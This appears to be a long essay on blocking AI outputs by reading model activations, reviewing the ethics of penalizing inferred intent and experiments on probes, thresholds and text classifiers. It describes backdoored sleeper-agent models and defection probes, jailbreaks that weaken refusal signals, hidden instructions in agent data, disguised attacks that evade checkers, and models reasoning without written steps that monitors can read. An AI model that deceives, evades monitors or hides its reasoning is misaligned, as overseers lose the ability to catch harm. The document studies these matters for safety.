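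Brennan-Marquez's version is a stronger objection to internal blocking, because no court would penalize a teacher for requesting a sample phishing email. However, both versions concern force, and a company that declines to write the email has not forced the teacher to do anything. The worry about expanding control is more relevant, because direct control takes little effort in software, so a rule that a company once enforced after complaints can become a filter on every sentence.

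*Think Again* (Wallace-Wolf 2021) defends the ban on criminalizing thought without relying on a link between punishment and force. It argues that people have a fundamental moral interest in thinking, which partly consists in believing and intending whatever seems warranted to them, even when they are mistaken. The same interest protects both odious and admirable intentions. It also suggests that someone might interfere with thinking without punishing a thought or altering a mind.

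### The user

A probe's score depends only on what the model computed from the conversation, so a teacher and a fraudster who write the same things get practically the same score. A block is therefore a response to what the user wrote and to what such writing has tended to accompany, so it does not punish the user's thought. The teacher may fairly object that the system still treats innocent and guilty purposes alike.

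The problem of proof returns if the company treats the score as evidence of purpose. Mendlow argues that people can rationally believe a stranger's statement of intention only if they have evidence that the stranger is trustworthy, such as a record of following through. A company usually has no such record for a user like the teacher, and the teacher has not stated a criminal intention. A score of 0.81 on the teacher's request is weaker evidence of purpose than the match by the haystack. The score might still be enough to justify withholding one answer, since the preventive argument requires only a sufficient risk, not a finding about what this user wants.

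Duff's objection to forcible prevention doesn't really apply to a refusal, because someone who won't lend a ladder to a neighbour who talks of burglary still leaves the decision to the neighbour. A refusal that explains the danger might serve as the kind of warning Duff recommends, but a generic error message would not, because it gives the user no reason to reconsider.

A refusal can interfere with thinking, even if it is not mind control in Mendlow's sense. Suppose a novelist is working out how a character would plan a poisoning, and the model stops in the middle of the scene. The novelist keeps every belief and intention but loses a means of developing them. The interest in thinking that Wallace-Wolf describes could plausibly extend to this loss, though it would not create a right to any particular tool. People who know that software scores every word may also stop asking about certain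 subjects altogether. Shaheed cites research finding that people change their behaviour under surveillance, and reports the suggestion that pervasive monitoring eventually changes what they think.

This is an objection to secrecy, and it also applies to text classifiers, which can have the same effect as reading activations. Shaheed suggests judging whether an influence on thought amounts to manipulation partly by whether people gave informed consent, and whether a platform clearly tells them when and why it removed something. A company that blocks an answer and offers only a vague apology does badly on the second criterion. Users who accept its terms of service may not have given informed consent either, if the terms don't explain that the company monitors activations.

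### The model

Blocking outputs based on internal computation most resembles punishing thought when the model itself is under suspicion, as in the 2024 insecure-code experiment described earlier. Anthropic called its detectors defection probes, and the specially trained models stood in for an AI system that hides a dangerous aim while its developers are watching.

The researchers built one probe from two short texts in which someone asks an AI whether it is helpful. The AI answers yes in one and no in the other. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction, which is the pattern of differences between the two. They then measured how far the activations for new prompts pointed in that direction. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen dangerous prompt higher than a randomly chosen safe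 one, was 99.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These probes read only the end of the prompt, so the scores came before the model had written a word. They also detected more than the date that triggered the insecure code, since prompts with the same date but no coding task, which the model would answer normally, scored low. A system that blocked coding answers based on these scores would be acting on something close to an intention alone.

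The result provides little evidence about models that become deceptive without being trained to, and it remained an open question whether their deception would leave a similar trace. Anthropic suspected that the deliberate training had made the signal unusually prominent. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, which suggests that many crude methods would have worked. The two-text method found no such separation in a model without the special training.

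Methods that translate activations into words do not easily solve the problem of proof. Dubach warns in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the decoded explanations can contain false claims and depend on which layer the researchers examine. Themes that recur across explanations need independent confirmation before anyone treats them as findings. An explanation in fluent English may persuade a reviewer more than a number does, without being more reliable.

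The possibility that a model will change course matters because blocking it too early can deprive the user of a useful answer. Suppose a model helping the malware analyst starts to compute a working exploit but would go on to explain how to remove the infection instead. If a probe stops the answer at its first high score, the analyst loses that explanation, and nobody learns that the model would have given a harmless answer. The analyst's loss is reason enough to object, whether or not the model deserved a chance to change course. Waiting would not help with a model that has a trained trigger, because the prompt that sets it off reliably produces insecure code.

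Mendlow suspects that the right to mental integrity comes from personhood, because the contents of a person's mind largely make them a distinctive individual. Anyone objecting on the model's behalf would need to show that the model has a similar interest. The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude’s unspoken thoughts* (2026) describes a method for reading concepts that Claude has not put into words. Anthropic compares this activity to a "global workspace", a theory of how thoughts in the human brain become available for reasoning and report. But the comparison is about function, and the company takes no position on whether Claude is conscious. Even if Claude had such an interest, training would intrude on it far more than a probe would, because training changes what the model computes, while a probe only reads the activations.

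There is also a practical reason not to reward a model for having innocent-looking activations. Dubach worries that this would teach the model to satisfy whoever reads them, which would make the readings less useful for finding problems. A company that wants reliable monitoring should therefore be wary of correcting a model's "thoughts" directly, whatever it believes about the model's rights.

### The company

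A company might reply that it is only inspecting its own product, not punishing thought. A carmaker that finds a suspicious vibration in a set of brakes can keep the car off the road without proving a fault beyond reasonable doubt. Because brakes have no mind, the carmaker doesn't have to give them a chance to reconsider, and it can redesign them without violating anyone's thoughts. On this view, a probe is a test instrument, and the company only has to decide whether it catches enough faults to justify the good answers it blocks.

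This reply works well for defection probes. If a model may be about to insert a security flaw that the user never requested, the user is the likely victim, and stopping the answer resembles a product recall. The reply works less well when the probe's score depends on the request, because activations reflect the customer's words as well as the company's weights. A notebook maker has no claim to inspect what people write in its notebooks. An AI company has a better claim, because its own system would be composing the answer.

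A ghostwriter is a closer comparison. Ghostwriters have to read a client's material to do the job, and they may turn down a commission that feels wrong without proof that the client is dishonest. But they would need much better grounds than a bad feeling to tell other people that the client is a criminal.

### When a refusal becomes something closer to punishment

Withholding an answer is not punishment in any ordinary sense. Mendlow describes criminal punishment as the severest form of sanction and censure, and a refusal need not condemn anyone. Mendlow also allows that some lighter penalties may escape the argument from mind control, much as a court may award damages for conduct it could not have forbidden. Even if a single refusal counted as a penalty, it would be lighter than most.

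Other responses to a high score are harder to describe as mere refusals. Suspending an account can cut a security analyst off from past work and from a tool their employer expects them to use. A report to the police may lead officers to visit someone who was writing a novel. A lasting risk label is less visible, but it can lower the threshold for blocking every later request without the user's knowledge. Each of these measures applies to a person and continues after the risky answer is gone. If the company acts because it believes the user probably had a bad purpose, it comes close to penalizing an inferred thought.

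The difficulty remains even if the measure isn't called a punishment. Mendlow notes that the argument against punishing thought may also rule out preventive detention imposed because of a thought, even if the state insists that the detention is not a punishment. *The Limits of “Punishment”* considers measures that can cause great hardship, such as traffic stops and post-conviction restrictions on gun ownership. It argues that calling them punishment achieves little, partly because judges are reluctant to extend defendants' rights on that basis. A suspended user would likewise gain little from having the suspension called a punishment, and would be better served by knowing the grounds for it.

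Mendlow's *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes* argues that punishment should target the criminal action and never the accompanying mental state as a separate wrong. This principle suggests a workable limit. A company could use a probe's score to stop an answer or select a conversation for review, but impose lasting penalties only for something the user wrote that breaks a published rule. A clear request for help attacking a named hospital would qualify, whatever the probe's score. If the malware analyst set off the probe twenty times in a month, a company that assigned risk labels based on scores would count each time as a sign of danger, even though a reviewer who read the conversations might find only ordinary work.

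## Experiments on what internal signals detect

A company that counts the malware analyst's twenty high scores as twenty signs of danger assumes that the probe detects harmful help. The probe may be responding only to the subject, since people who write malware and people who remove it use much the same vocabulary. Experiments can distinguish the two, for instance by replacing a request's harmful content with something innocent and checking whether the score drops.

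### Alarming words and familiar phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate published collections of harmful requests from ordinary instructions. On new prompts from the same collections, the probes were right more than 98% of the time. But when they trained the probes on one collection of harmful requests and tested them on two others, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the requests, depending on the model and the collection.

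They then tried naive Bayes, a much cruder method that counts words and short phrases. It scored between 84% and 100% on the original test, mostly above 95%. So the near-perfect result did not require understanding harm, although two methods can reach the same answers in different ways.

In a more direct experiment, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, replaced the harmful content of each request but kept its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detected harm should have passed these new versions, but the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions so that they no longer followed the phrasing of the harmful collection, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100%. The probes had largely learned to detect that phrasing rather than harm.

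Such a giveaway can be as small as a full stop. Llorente-Saguer (2026) noticed in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that the harmful prompts in one popular collection all end with a full stop, while the ordinary instructions that researchers often pair with them usually do not. A classifier using only this punctuation could separate the two almost perfectly.

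Single words can also affect what probes flag. Wang and colleagues tested their probes on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions, so the malware analyst would have good reason to worry about a system that relied on such probes.

These results are stronger evidence against a common way of training probes than against probes in general. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation, fitted simple probes to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and tested them partly on collections not used in the fitting. Across 12 small models, the average AUROC was 0.982, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The two studies used different models and training prompts and probed different tokens, so it is hard to say which difference explains the better result.

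McKenzie and colleagues took precautions against shortcuts of this kind. Their probes look for "high-stakes" interactions, in which the model's answer or action could have serious real-world consequences, and the researchers removed training examples whose labels could be guessed from a few words. Even so, a probe gave a high-stakes score to someone who had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit and wondered whether this was wrong. Without the word "emergency", it scored the message as low-stakes. The probe could also score a message too low, for example when the message talked of "responsible money laundering". The researchers wrote these prompts to fool the probe, so the results show that such mistakes happen but not how often. A high-stakes conversation also isn't necessarily a harmful one. Someone asking about chest pain is in a high-stakes conversation, and a system that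 blocked it would deny help to a person who may urgently need it.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A probe can also detect a coming refusal instead of harm, because models refuse most harmful requests and few harmless ones. To separate the two, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations from models' correct decisions with those from their mistakes, which were harmless instructions they had refused and harmful ones they had accepted.

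"LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately" compares activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which comes slightly later because the software adds a few formatting tokens. At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so harmful instructions that a model had accepted resembled harmful ones it had refused. At the end of the formatting tokens, the activations grouped by the model's decision, so a harmless instruction that the model was about to refuse resembled a harmful one. Two probes placed a few tokens apart can therefore measure different things, and the later one may repeat the model's mistake.

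Grouping alone does not show that the model uses either signal, so Zhao and colleagues altered the activations. They calculated a harmfulness direction, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions, and added it while the model processed a harmless instruction. When they also asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, its answer changed from "No" to "Certainly", meaning yes. Adding a refusal direction, which tends to make a model refuse an ordinary request, generally left the answer as "No". This is fairly strong evidence that the harmfulness signal affects how the model assesses a request, and does not merely accompany certain words.

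The same work also supports reading activations, because some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal intact. On jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, a classifier based on the harmfulness signal in the Qwen2 model was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a text classifier. The harmfulness classifier was also good at recognizing harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, so a probe could in principle help some users get an answer. Llorente-Saguer found that harmful prompts remained just as easy to detect in models whose ability to refuse had been removed. However, *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks can suppress both signals before the model starts to answer.

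Researchers have not found a single concept of harm inside the model. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied between categories of risk. Llorente-Saguer obtained two directions from the same layer, one by pooling the activations for all the tokens and the other by reading only the last token. The directions were 73 degrees apart, where 90 would mean no relation, yet harmful prompts scored well above harmless ones on both. All these signals come from the request, so none of them shows whether the model was about to give harmful help.

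### Requests and help, passage by passage

Alfano and colleagues ran the most thorough test of that question. Their test set contained 6,282 conversations, typically about 19,000 tokens long, in which a model worked as an agent, running commands and reading the results. Just over half came from deployment data, and the rest were simulated attacks and material from outside suppliers. A labelling model divided each conversation into passages, each covering one request, action or explanation. It then worked through a fixed set of policy questions about each passage, using only the conversation up to that point. If an answer was uncertain, it moved to more specific questions or followed both possible answers, and it labelled the passage only when every route led to the same verdict.

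Labelling by passage matters most when the model refuses. If a whole conversation carries one label, a refusal inside a harmful conversation counts as harmful, and the probe learns to keep its score high throughout. A system using that probe would block the refusal along with any safe advice in it. It would also miss the moment when a persistent user got the model to help, because the score would already be high. This is why probes trained on conversation labels located harm so poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored about 0.62 at picking out harmful help, while matched probes trained on passage labels scored about 0.86.

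The table compares the finished probe with three general-purpose language models used as text classifiers. All thresholds come from the 5% setting.

| Result | Probe | Text classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 52.0% to 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 3.5% to 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 85.8% to 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 4.8% to 5.9% |
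| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0% to 0.09% |
| Harmful security requests caught | 78.7% | 74.8% to 76.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 5.73% | 2.3% to 3.3% |

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for the best text classifier, Kimi K3, but it also flagged more harmless passages. It was only slightly better than the classifier at identifying which conversations contained harm. Its advantage in locating harmful passages is valuable to a company that wants to stop an answer at the right sentence, but matters much less to one whose only response is to close the session.

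At this setting, the probe caught 94.7% of harmful requests and 92.4% of harmful help. At a stricter setting that aimed to flag only 1% of harmless conversations, it caught 71.4% and 62.3%. Alfano and colleagues don't explain the gap between requests and help. The gap was wider for the text classifiers (Kimi K3 caught 84.9% of requests and 67.5% of help at the 5% setting), so the cause is probably the material rather than the activations. People often state their aim in a request, while the help may consist of commands that would be routine in other contexts.

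In one example, a user presents the destruction of billing records as part of an ordinary shutdown, and the model responds with a standard command that overwrites a file with random data. The probe flagged both the request and the command, while Kimi K3 flagged neither. Administrators use the same command to wipe old disks, so only the surrounding conversation makes it harmful here. The probe keeps a running summary of earlier tokens, which probably helps it in such cases. The summary may also make the probe's score slow to fall after an alarming request, even if the model has moved on to something harmless, such as a refusal. The researchers do not report how often the probe flagged refusals.

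In the replay of 1,282 successful attacks, the probe flagged 1,171 before the answer began and only 24 more during it. This cut the estimated success rate of all attempted attacks from 8.27% to 0.56%. The result is impressive for detecting dangerous requests, but it provides little evidence about whether the probe can detect dangerous help in an answer, because so few attacks reached that stage unflagged. The attackers also had no chance to adapt to the probe.

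The probe's false positives would fall most heavily on people asking harmless security questions. It flagged 5.73% of 750 such questions, or 43, compared with 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, or about 18, so most programmers would rarely notice it. The rate for security questions was ten times as high even though each was a single message, while a coding session could run to a million tokens and offer many more chances for a false alarm. The text classifiers flagged only 17 to 25 of the security questions. Some of the difference reflects where the thresholds were set, since the probe also caught slightly more of the harmful requests. But across the range of low false-positive rates, the text classifiers still did slightly better on these isolated questions.

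The probe's rate of false alarms varied widely around the average. With the same thresholds, it flagged 2.5% of harmless conversations from the simulated attacks, 6.9% of those from deployment data and 19.3% of those from the security company Gray Swan, though the last figure rests on a small sample. A version trained only on simulated attacks scored 0.70 at finding harmful passages in the deployment and supplier data, where 0.5 is chance. Adding deployment and supplier data to the training raised the score to 0.84. The failure that Wang and colleagues found on unfamiliar collections therefore persists in a milder form, even with hundreds of thousands of training passages.

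### When another model supplies the labels

The probe flagged 93.1% of the passages that the labelling model called harmful, so this figure measures agreement with the labelling model. The same workflow labelled the training and test sets, so if a probe learns the workflow's consistent mistakes, repeating them will count as success. Suppose the labelling model calls 1,000 passages harmful, but 100 of them are legitimate defensive work. A probe that copied every label would appear to catch 100% of the harm with no false positives, while wrongly flagging those 100 passages.

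Alfano and colleagues read some of the passages that the probe flagged but the labelling model had called harmless, and found harm that the labelling model had missed. This check could only make the probe look better. Finding mistakes that the probe and the labelling model share would require reading passages that both called harmful, preferably with help from professionals who defend computer systems. The labelling model also left only 99 of about 117,000 requests and pieces of help in the test set without a label. A panel of security analysts would probably have been undecided more often, since the researchers describe the boundary between defence and attack as often highly nuanced.

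The labels also complicate the comparison with text classifiers, because the probe learned from more than a million labelled passages, while each text classifier received a written policy and one attempt per passage. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can beat such a classifier without beating the longer process that produced the labels. Comparing the probe with a text classifier trained on the same labels would have been a fairer test of whether activations are better evidence than text. When McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with trained text classifiers, the probes did better than one with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) but worse than one with 8 billion, possibly because the larger classifier was poorly tuned.

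GPT-4o wrote the training examples for the high-stakes probes and also labelled the real conversations used to test them. People who checked samples mostly agreed with its labels, sometimes more than they agreed with one another's. But the researchers had discarded every conversation that GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 out of 10 for stakes or was unsure about, so this agreement is reassuring only about clear cases. A live system also has to handle ambiguous conversations, where wrongful blocks are probably most common.

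The security questions in the table are useful partly because their labels came from CyberSecEval, an existing set of tests, rather than from the labelling model. The probe's large lead disappeared on these questions. This may be because the labels were no longer the kind it was trained on, or because it was trained on long sessions and tested here on single questions. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

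Researchers use "harmful intent" to mean a purpose that a reader would infer from the text. None of these studies labels intent by finding out what a user went on to do. An experiment can compare a probe's output on a request with its output on the help that follows, but no dataset records what the teacher actually planned to do with the phishing email.

### One threshold and many requests

A probe can rank examples very well and still perform poorly at the threshold a company would use. The high-stakes probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91, but with false positives held to 1%, the best one caught only about 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best text classifier caught about 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that their probes and most of the text classifiers were unfit to be used alone where a false positive would directly affect a user.

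In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found a more extreme case when testing whether probes could predict if an agent would carry out a malicious instruction hidden in data it had just read. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. The study's main probe raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases at a threshold meant to allow 10%. The exact figures mean little with so few cases and only one small agent, but the gap between how well the first probe ranked cases and how many it detected is large enough to take seriously.

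False alarms also accumulate. If each harmless request has a chance p of triggering a flag, and the requests are independent, the chance of at least one flag in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 5%, Gao calculates about a 40% chance of at least one false flag over ten requests and 64% over twenty. At the 5.73% that Alfano and colleagues measured for harmless security questions, an analyst who asked ten would have about a 45% chance. These calculations assume that requests are independent, but real requests are not. An analyst who works on the same kind of malware all week will tend to get either no flags or many, and one who gets many could easily look like a persistent attacker.

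### When the model changes

A probe is fitted to one version of a model, and companies replace their models often. If they keep the old probe and threshold, users may run into new blocks after an update. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this in 18 comparisons covering 16 public model updates. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update and left it unchanged afterwards.

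If harmless scores roughly follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share above a threshold T is about

1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1 and T is 2.33, so that the system flags 1% of harmless prompts. If an update raises every score by 1.3, then (T − μ) / σ falls to 1.03 and the system flags about 15%. Harmful prompts have risen by the same amount and still outscore harmless ones just as often, so the AUROC has not changed. A company that checked only the AUROC would see nothing wrong.

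When Shire and Kim moved a probe from the raw version of Mistral 7B to the version trained to follow instructions, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by less than 0.006. A probe on another layer went from flagging 5.3% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts to flagging 48%. Across the 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. In that one, the probe's detection of harmful prompts also dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, so an outdated threshold can endanger the public as well as inconvenience users.

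Eight of the ten increases came from a group made up mostly of conversions from raw models to chat assistants, which change a model more than many routine updates do. In four comparisons between later stages of training, the false-positive rate changed by less than a quarter. The researchers make no claim about any deployed system, but the study establishes that a company needs to check its threshold before releasing a new model, as a careful one presumably would.

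Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, studied how well probes rank examples, rather than their thresholds, and found that the damage depended heavily on the kind of update. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save computing, rarely did much damage. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for private information were more fragile than probes for harmfulness, which were more fragile than probes for whether a model would refuse. New probes trained on the updated models typically recovered about 98% of the lost performance, which shows that the information was still in the activations but the old probes no longer read it correctly.

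Duan repaired the old probes by translating the new activations back into the old form, which needed no new labels and restored the ranking in all 111 cases that required repair. Shire and Kim found that such a translation can leave the false-positive rate well off its target. Recomputing the threshold from a stored set of harmless prompts worked better, but an attacker who planted ten carefully chosen harmful prompts among 1,000 stored ones could push the threshold so high that the probe caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts. The method also protects only the kinds of user whose prompts are in the set. If the set contains no security questions, a company could restore its 1% average false-positive rate and still block far more of the analyst's work than before.

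### What the model's own computation adds

Some of the appeal of internal blocking comes from the idea that activations reveal something the text conceals. Gao points out a limit to this. Let O be everything the model has read and written so far, A its activations, and Y the outcome that a company wants to predict. The model computes A from O by a fixed procedure, so

I(Y; A | O) = 0

which means that once O is known, A provides no further information about Y. Someone with a copy of the model and the conversation could compute the activations again. Probes can still be worth using, because a real text classifier has limited computing power and training data and may miss patterns that the model's own processing makes easy to find.

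Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, measured how much the original run matters in practice. In one task, models judged whether people in online anecdotes had behaved badly, after the user had hinted at a preferred verdict. In another, an agent decided whether to accept a software change, and the data it retrieved contained a hidden instruction to accept. The researchers trained monitors to predict from the activations whether the hint or instruction had changed the model's answer. Some monitors read the original run, while others read a rerun in which the researchers had paraphrased the text, changed its formatting or added an introductory instruction.

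The monitors that read the original run did best in every setting, but they beat the best alternative by at most 0.014 AUROC. Their advantage was larger when the paraphrase changed what the model did, as one would expect if the new wording had led the model to a different decision. Oldfield and colleagues did not test requests for harmful help, and every monitor read activations from the same model, so their results do not show that a text classifier would have done equally well.

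When the researchers replayed the exact text of a conversation through the same model, monitors trained on the replay performed almost identically to monitors trained on the live run. If a user disputed a block, a company that had kept the conversation, the model version and the probe could therefore compute the score again weeks later. A reviewer could also change a word or two, as McKenzie and colleagues did with "emergency", and see whether the score still crossed the threshold.

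## Experiments on judging the answer instead

An analyst who disputes a block may object that the company could have let the model finish and checked what it wrote. If judging the answer prevents as much harm as reading activations, internal blocking fails the test of necessity, because a less restrictive measure would have worked. A company can judge answers during training, so that the model learns to write ones that are safe to release, or it can check each answer with a text classifier when the model is in use. OpenAI has published experiments on the first approach and Anthropic on the second.

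### Training a model to give a safe answer

OpenAI used to train its models either to answer a request in full or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how brittle this was with two versions of a question about igniting fireworks material electrically from a distance. Both asked for the same technical details, but OpenAI's o3 model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording. An attacker could therefore get past such a model by rephrasing a request, and an honest user could be refused because of clumsy wording.

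Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the request. The model first learns from examples that either answer in full, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a brief reason and some alternatives. It then practises on its own, and two scoring models rate each answer it writes. One gives a score s for how well the answer keeps to OpenAI's safety policy, and the other a score h for how much it helps the user, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

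r = h × s

Suppose the malware analyst asks how a piece of ransomware spreads, and the reward is helpfulness (h) times safety (s). The scores here are invented. Working attack code might get h = 0.9 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare apology is safe but nearly useless, so h = 0.1 and s = 1 give 0.1. An explanation of the technique and how to block it might get 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and the same explanation with somewhat too much detail 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Training therefore pushes the model towards the explanation without the extra detail. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a clear reason for refusing, so a good refusal can still earn some reward when the policy allows no direct answer.

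OpenAI rewrote the policy to match. It now restricts answers that would materially lower the barrier to doing harm, so the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but no usable procedure. The user's purpose matters only when they state a wish to do harm. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model refuses to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. That exception seems right, since it depends on what the user wrote.

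Safe completion can also withhold information that a user legitimately needs. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, withheld the figures when given the innocent-looking version of the fireworks question, which o3 had answered. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets and offered a circuit template without numbers. A licensed professional who needed the numbers would have found o3's answer more useful.

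### How well it worked

The cleanest comparison used two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Yuan and colleagues gave both about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, over half of them about wrongdoing, and had another model grade the answers. On dual-use requests, the safe-completion version gave unsafe answers less often and was slightly more helpful. On malicious requests, the two versions were about equally safe overall, but the safe-completion version did slightly worse on those about wrongdoing. The researchers think these extra failures were mostly minor.

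The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 was clearer. The share of safe answers rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method can't account for all of the improvement.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about wrongdoing. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful 30% of the time.

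On the automated helpfulness scale, which runs from 1 to 4, a bare refusal scores 1 and general safety advice scores 2. The largest gain in the controlled test, more than a full point, came on malicious requests, so much of it may consist of more informative refusals. The gain was small on dual-use requests, which would matter more to the teacher and the analyst.

None of these tests included a probe, but they suggest that a model can often give a useful answer to a worrying question without giving a dangerous one. This counts against safeguards that decide from the request alone, as some probes do, because when they block a request, the model has no chance to give such an answer.

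The results are less reassuring about catastrophic misuse. The human reviewers judged about one answer in ten unsafe, even though the prompts came from ordinary users rather than determined attackers. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. That is an improvement, but milder failures on average are not enough when the harm could be a pandemic.

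OpenAI seems to agree that safe completions are not enough on their own. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) credits them with making the faster, non-reasoning version of GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at handling requests for illicit advice, but reports that this version did worse on threatening hate speech. OpenAI also turned on additional biological and chemical safeguards for the reasoning version as a precaution, although it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

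A year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model safely completed more unsafe requests and needlessly refused fewer harmless ones than its predecessor. But OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary, covering more dual-use subjects, to users it has flagged as potentially high risk. For those users, a judgment about the person again affects what the model will answer. If probe scores contributed to such a flag, the malware analyst could start getting vaguer answers to ordinary questions, and would find this harder to notice, and therefore to dispute, than a refusal.

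Companies could also use internal signals to improve an answer instead of blocking it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an earlier method, SafeSteer, that alters a model's activations as it writes to steer the answer towards safe content. *ALTSTEER*'s own method keeps the refusal but is meant to turn it into an explanation with constructive alternatives.

### When harmless wording carries harmful content

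Checking an answer works only if the checker can understand it, and coded exchanges like the riddle about "winter's breath" are meant to prevent that.

Cunningham and colleagues tested how much it helps to read the request and the answer together. The older system used one classifier for the request and a smaller one for the answer, while the new one used a single classifier that read both. Testers tried to find an attack that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The researchers later built a version of the joint check that needs less computing power, in which a small classifier passes about a tenth of traffic to a larger one.

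| Check | Test queries | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 queries | User traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer separately | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Together, in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% |

The joint check had about half the rate of serious failures and refused about half as much user traffic. Safeguards usually improve one of these and worsen the other, so a company should find this attractive whatever it thinks about probes.

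The counts are small, though. If the first two systems had been equally vulnerable, chance would have produced a split at least this favourable to the joint check about one time in four. Including the two-stage version lowers that to about 8%, but its testers had different questions and rewards. The first two systems also guarded different Claude models, but Cunningham and colleagues doubt this mattered much. A more serious problem is that the joint check used a larger model to read the answers, which made it about 50% more expensive to run and may explain some of the improvement. Context probably still helps, because the key to a coded answer is often in the request.

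Disguise can also make the model's answers worse. When two attacks hid both the request and the answer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. A text check that forces attackers to use codes therefore reduces the quality of the help they get, even when they evade it. The researchers worry that attackers will find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

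All three systems in the table read text. Their results favour giving the checker more context, which a company could do without looking at activations. The evidence for adding a probe comes from another experiment by Cunningham and colleagues, which used about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers. A probe came close to matching the better of two text classifiers, and combining it with that classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers did. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with those of the text classifiers, so it caught some attacks that they missed.

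The researchers chose the combination's weights using the same attacks they tested it on, which somewhat inflates the result, although equal weights did nearly as well. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. The experiment is decent evidence that a probe adds protection against disguised requests for weapons. But it is no reason for a company to let the probe overrule a text classifier that has classified the whole exchange as harmless, especially on a subject as ordinary as a phishing lesson.

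### Reasoning that leaves no text

A text-based monitor can also read a model's written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3-mini on programming tasks. They found that having another model read o3-mini's reasoning could work far better than checking only its actions and outputs. This advantage depends on the model needing to write its reasoning down.

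Recent models need to do so less. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

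One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and put the figure at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier forecast that models would reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

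The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this silent reasoning to how well a model predicts text after its initial training, and companies are always trying to improve that prediction.

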